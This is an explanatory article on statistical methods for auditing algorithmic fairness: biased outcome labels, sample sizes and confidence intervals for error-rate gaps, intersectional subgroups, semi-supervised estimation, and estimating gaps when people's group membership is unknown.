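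Obermeyer (2025), in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, urged regulators to test whether a health algorithm predicts what its developer says it does. An algorithm that predicts cost would pass that test if its developer said it predicts cost, so a hospital would still have to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, puts much of this responsibility on health system leaders, who choose which tools to buy. Runquist warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are developing the governance needed to detect inequity, while federal requirements are narrowing.

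### Outcomes judged by people or language models

Sometimes the recorded outcome is an opinion. For example, hiring algorithms may learn from supervisors' ratings, which Obermeyer and colleagues note are affected by race and gender bias. If supervisors underrate good workers in one group, a tool that predicts the ratings perfectly will have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 in every group, but it will still reject some good workers in that group.

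Language models that label text can also make mistakes that follow a pattern. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) studied 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a small language model had labelled as remote or not. The model almost never labelled an on-site job as remote, so it would have seemed highly accurate to someone who checked only the jobs it labelled remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs. Those it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it found, because better-paid jobs tend to have longer postings, which may mention remote work only once. As a result, the pay gap between remote and on-site jobs looked nearly 40% smaller than it was. Labelling more postings would not have helped, because the model would have kept making the same mistakes.

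The study compares jobs, not groups of people, so it is not direct evidence of demographic bias. But the same thing could happen in a fairness audit. Suppose a language model labels each person as a fraudster or not from investigators' notes, and the notes on group A are longer. If it misses 55% of the fraudsters in A and 10% of those in B, whether or not they were flagged, the measured PPVs are 0.36 for A and 0.45 for B, although the true ones are 0.80 and 0.50.

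The TPRs would be correct in that example, but they would not be if investigators wrote longer notes about flagged people. It would be even worse if the labelling model read the same files as the fraud tool and made the same mistakes. Its labels would then match every flag, and the tool would appear perfect in both groups.

Farahat recommends that two readers use a written rule to check a sample of the model's positive and negative labels, without seeing the outcome under study, which in this case was pay. One person's judgements about remote work followed pay about three times as closely when the salaries were visible as when they were hidden, although the evidence for this difference is only suggestive. The equivalent in a fairness audit would be to hide each person's group and flag from the readers.

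The same kind of check could repair the records in the first example, where half of A's fraudsters were missing. The agency had recorded 300 flagged and 450 unflagged people in A as honest. It could reinvestigate 90 of each, and would expect to find about 60 fraudsters in the first sample and 10 in the second. Scaling these counts up to all 300 and 450 people gives 200 and 50 missing fraudsters, which restores the true table. This works only if a more careful investigation can establish the truth, which is often possible for benefit claims but rarely for crimes that nobody reported.

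## Estimating the gaps from a limited sample

Careful investigations take time, so an agency usually knows the true outcomes of only a sample of people. Even if those outcomes are recorded correctly, the measured gap will differ from the true one by chance. The size of the error depends on how many people are used to calculate each rate, which can be far fewer than the whole sample.

### Sample size

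A group's TPR is a share of its positives, so its sample size is the number of positives, not the number of people. If a sample contains n_A positives from group A and n_B from group B, the standard error of the TPR difference is

√[TPR_A × (1 − TPR_A) / n_A + TPR_B × (1 − TPR_B) / n_B].

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true difference. The original fraud tool has a TPR of 0.80 in both groups, with 500 positives in one and 200 in the other, so the standard error of the TPR difference is 0.033. If the agency knows the outcomes of only a tenth of each group, it has about 50 and 20 positives, and the standard error rises to 0.106.

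| Gap | People used in A and B | Interval, all outcomes known | Interval, a tenth known |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 500 and 200 positives | ±0.07 | ±0.21 |
| FPR | 500 and 800 negatives | ±0.04 | ±0.14 |
| PPV | 500 and 320 flagged | ±0.07 | ±0.21 |
| NPV | 500 and 680 unflagged | ±0.04 | ±0.12 |

These intervals treat the 2,000 people as a sample of everyone the tool might screen. If the agency cares only about those 2,000 and knows all their outcomes, it knows the gaps exactly.

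Rare outcomes require much larger samples. If 1% of a group commits fraud, the agency must investigate about 20,000 group members to find 200 fraudsters. If the group makes up 5% of claimants, a simple random sample would need about 400,000 people. Sampling each group separately avoids the increase to 400,000, but the agency must still investigate about 20,000 members of this group because it can't tell who committed fraud beforehand.

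In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) simulate a predictor with TPRs of 0.95 and 0.90 in two groups. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group are positives. To have a 95% chance of measuring the 0.05 gap to within 0.01, an auditor needs at least 96,000 known outcomes, of which about 3,800 are positives from the smaller group. They also tested four real datasets with 50 to 200 known outcomes, where many estimates of the TPR gap were two or three times too large and many had the wrong sign.

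The standard error formula is also unreliable when counts are small. If the tool catches all 20 fraudsters in B's sample, the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if B's TPR were certain to be 1. A simple Bayesian method that Ji and colleagues describe initially assumes that every TPR from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates on the data. For 20 out of 20, it gives a 95% range of 0.84 to 1.00.

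### Why finding no gap is not finding parity

Suppose an auditor with a tenth of the outcomes finds that the tool caught 40 of 50 fraudsters in group A and 14 of 20 in group B. The TPR difference is 0.10, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.33. This is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a very large gap. If the true TPRs were 0.80 and 0.70, only about one in seven audits of this size would show a significant difference.

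To support a claim of parity, an auditor can choose a tolerance in advance and check whether the whole interval lies within it. The fraud tool would fail this test at a tolerance of 0.05 even if all 2,000 outcomes were known and the measured TPR difference were zero, because the interval would run from −0.07 to 0.07. The police face recognition test had the same weakness, since it produced only seven false alerts.

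### The largest gap over many groups

When an auditor compares many groups and reports the largest gap, chance errors tend to make that gap larger than the true one. Suppose every group has a true TPR of 0.80 and 50 positives in the sample. The true gap is zero, but the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured TPRs is about 0.06 with two groups, 0.17 with ten and 0.24 with forty. With more groups, chance is more likely to push one measured TPR well above 0.80 and another well below it.

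Lum and colleagues found this upward bias in every summary they tested, including the average deviation and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, and the bias grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands, even if the true differences were the same.

Their correction applies to the variance of the groups' rates, for which they derive

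average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

An auditor can estimate the last term, subtract it, and set any negative result to zero. In the example with 50 positives per group, the measured TPRs have an average variance of 0.0032. This equals the squared standard error, 0.80 × 0.20 / 50, so the subtraction leaves zero.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. Auditors often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result each time. Resampling adds a second round of chance variation, so the amount to subtract roughly doubles. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally large groups with no true differences between them. None of the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance when they applied no correction or only the first one, but 99.7% did when they applied both.

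For a model that predicts whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, the uncorrected intervals showed clear TPR differences by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny. People over 85, for example, made up only 0.1% of the test data.

The variance can be small, however, even when the largest gap is large. If one group out of forty had a TPR of 0.50 and the rest had 0.80, the largest gap would be 0.30 but the standard deviation only 0.05. An auditor worried about a single badly served group can instead simulate groups with equal rates and the same sample sizes, then check whether the largest observed gap exceeds what chance would usually produce. Gao and Gronsbell also point to a bootstrap method by Cherian and Candès that bounds all the groups' gaps jointly.

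*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows how much such a baseline can matter. The study adjusted models' thresholds to achieve equalised odds on US census survey data. The hardest-hit combination of race and sex lost a median of 7.6 percentage points more accuracy than the population as a whole. But rerunning the unadjusted model with a different random seed and sample gave a corresponding figure of 5.6 points.

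### Gaps hidden in intersecting groups

Dropping small groups from an audit would reduce the noise, but it could hide errors affecting the people the tool serves worst. Suppose men and women each make up half of the fraudsters in both group A and group B, and the original tool catches the following numbers of each.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 215 of 250 (0.86) | 185 of 250 (0.74) | 400 of 500 (0.80) |
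| Group B | 65 of 100 (0.65) | 95 of 100 (0.95) | 160 of 200 (0.80) |
| Both | 280 of 350 (0.80) | 280 of 350 (0.80) | 560 of 700 (0.80) |

The TPR is equal between A and B and between men and women, yet the tool catches 95% of the fraudsters among women in B and only 65% among men in B. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case in which a classifier selects all Black men and all white women but nobody else. If each combination of race and sex has the same number of people, the classifier selects half of each race and half of each sex. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it.

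One remedy is to check every combination of characteristics, but even ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching a rich set of subgroups for violations is as hard as a learning problem that no known fast method always solves. In practice, though, ordinary machine learning methods can often find the violations. The researchers used such methods to train classifiers with approximately equal FPRs across a very large set of subgroups, defined by 18 characteristics in a dataset on communities and crime.

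Finer groups also contain fewer positives. If the agency knew a tenth of the outcomes in the table, it would have about ten fraudsters of each sex in B. The interval for the difference between the sexes' TPRs would be ±0.33, too wide to establish a gap of 0.30.

Noise can also make narrowing one gap appear to widen another. In Tomar's tests, when an adjustment narrowed a gap by race or sex, a measure for groups defined by both got worse 69.9% of the time. Rerunning the unadjusted models produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. The figure for equalised-odds thresholds was 94.2%, but it fell to 61.7% among the few cases accurate enough for an auditor to accept, which is not clearly different from the 55.0% baseline.

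### Using people whose outcomes are unknown

An agency that has investigated only some people still has everyone's score, flag and group. Semi-supervised estimation uses this information to measure the gaps more precisely. Researchers call people with known outcomes labelled and the rest unlabelled. The method works as follows:

1. Within each group, fit a model to the labelled people that predicts fraud from the score, the flag and other data, such as age.
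2. Use the model to give each unlabelled person a probability of fraud.
3. Add up the probabilities, as with the calibrated scores earlier, to estimate how many fraudsters the tool flagged and how many it missed, and calculate the rates from these totals.
4. Subtract one group's rate from the other's.

The result is more precise than an estimate from the labelled people alone because a small sample may happen to contain too many flagged or high-scoring people, and the unlabelled data can correct this by showing how common such people are. For the fraud tool with a tenth of its outcomes known, using just the flags would narrow the interval for the TPR difference from ±0.21 to about ±0.19. Larger gains require scores and other data that predict the outcome well.

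Gao and Gronsbell's version, Infairness, assumes that labels are missing completely at random, for example when an agency investigates a simple random sample. The method also works with random samples of fixed size within each group. If the chance of being labelled depends on other recorded data, the method needs reweighting. The assumption fails entirely if the agency labels only the people it flags.

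As the labelled sample grows, the estimated gap approaches the true one even if the model in step 1 is wrong, as long as the model includes a constant term, the score and the flag. Fitting such a model makes the predicted number of fraudsters match the actual number among labelled people, both overall and among those flagged, so errors about individuals cancel out in the totals. A poor model can still make the estimate less precise, because the proof that Infairness has a lower variance than using labelled people alone assumes the model is correct.

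Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness in two medical audits. One compared how well a model detected depression from the hospital records of White and non-White intensive-care patients. Experts had labelled 872 of the patients, and the other 28,766 were unlabelled. When it used age, sex, marital status and insurance as well as the model's score, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated TPR and FPR gaps by at least 43.5%. Neither gap was statistically significant.

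The other audit used 500 labelled and 64,740 unlabelled chest X-rays to compare how well a model detects enlarged hearts in women and men. The variance of the estimated TPR gap fell by 60.9%. For the FPR gap, the paper reports a 56.3% reduction, but its efficiency ratio of 1.97 implies 49%. The more precise estimates suggested a possible TPR gap between the sexes.

Halving the variance narrows an interval by only 29%, so the fraud tool's ±0.21 would become ±0.15. Getting the same improvement from more labels would require twice as many, which is a lot of extra work when a specialist may need 10 minutes to label one hospital discharge summary. Infairness also doesn't make a very small audit reliable. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, its intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, as did those of the other methods.

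### Bayesian calibration and prediction-powered inference

Ji and colleagues also use data from unlabelled people, but make stronger assumptions. For each group, their method fits a three-parameter curve that converts scores into probabilities. It assumes that the groups' parameters come from a shared distribution, so labels from other groups help estimate the curve for a group with few labels. The method produces a distribution of plausible gaps, which an auditor can use to calculate the probability that the true gap is within a chosen tolerance.

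The gains can be large when labels are scarce. With 200 labels, the method cut the average error in the estimated TPR gap between men and women from 16.3 percentage points to 4.3 for a neural network predicting income. But for the same type of network on German credit data, the error in the gap between men and women rose from 0.7 points to 1.6.

If the curve does not fit the true relationship between scores and outcomes, collecting more labels will not remove the error. Ji and colleagues found that their intervals became too narrow as labels were added. Gao and Gronsbell simulated a case in which the score's quality also depended on another characteristic. The method underestimated the TPR gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000. When the curve was right, it was the most precise method they tested. It is therefore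 most attractive for very small samples, although the curve is also hardest to check in those samples.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the estimate from labelled people and corrects it using predictions for everyone. If predictions average higher for labelled people than for unlabelled people, the sample probably contains too many positives, and the method adjusts for that. According to Gao and Gronsbell, most theory for this approach assumes that the labelled share stays roughly constant as the data grow, while Infairness allows it to become negligible. Infairness also refits the predictions using extra data about each person. Gao and Gronsbell do not test the two methods against each other, so their results do not show which is more precise.

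### When group membership is missing

Sometimes an auditor knows the outcomes but not each person's group. US lenders, for example, are generally not allowed to collect the race of applicants for credit cards or car loans, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses, using census data. One such analysis supported a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) show in *Fairness Under Unawareness* how guessing people's group can distort a gap. In their example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and in a poor neighbourhood the numbers are reversed. One lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. Another approves 70% of advantaged and 80% of disadvantaged applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The table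 gives the gap in approval rates in percentage points. The last two rows are calculated from the same counts.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 10 |
| Assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group | 100 | 46 |
| Counting everyone partly in each group, by probability | 40 | 18 |
| All gaps compatible with the neighbourhood data | 40 | −14 to 94 |

Assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group exaggerates the gap because it counts approved disadvantaged applicants in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged, and rejected advantaged applicants in the poor one as disadvantaged. Using probabilities gives the exact gap for the first lender, which treats neighbours alike. It overstates the gap for the second lender, which favours disadvantaged applicants over their neighbours, and would understate it for a lender that did the reverse.

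Chen and colleagues then estimated race from location in about 17 million US mortgage applications for which the true race was recorded. Assigning a single race to each applicant overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using probabilities understated them. Requiring a higher probability before assigning a race made the overstatement worse. It also left more applicants out of the calculation, from 6.5% when the required probability was 50% to 63% when it was 90%.

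These are gaps in selection rates, but the same problem affects TPR, TNR, PPV and NPV. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) prove that the data generally allow a range of gaps unless the clues perfectly predict either the group or both the decision and the true outcome. For the second lender, the auditor would see 73 approvals in the rich neighbourhood. Only 30 disadvantaged people applied there, so between 43 and 70 approvals went to advantaged applicants. The 27 approvals in the poor neighbourhood could all have gone to either group. Together, these limits give the range from −14 to 94, and more applicants in the same proportions would not narrow it.

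If all 200 applicants would have repaid, the approval rates in this example are also TPRs. Usually only some would have repaid, and the auditor needs each group's share of those applicants, but census data give each group's share of all residents. Stronger clues or assumptions can narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges in a lending example that used location or income, but narrow ones in a drug-dosing study that used genetic data to infer race. For health data, *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers ways to test how errors in the group probabilities affect a measured gap, and warns that these probabilities may be least accurate for the smallest groups.

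Incomplete group data can also affect which fix an auditor recommends. In Tomar's tests, hiding some or all group labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%, although the reruns also used different samples of people. Tomar hid the labels only while training and adjusting the models, and used complete labels to measure the gaps, so the result doesn't show that auditors can measure gaps reliably without knowing people's groups.

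Asking a random sample of people which group they belong to would avoid much of the guesswork, if the law allows it and enough of them answer. In the EU, auditors should check the current text of the AI Act before relying on older guidance about using sensitive data to detect bias. The European Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026 (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments have since taken effect, according to the Slovenian news report *Nova pravila za umetno inteligenco*.
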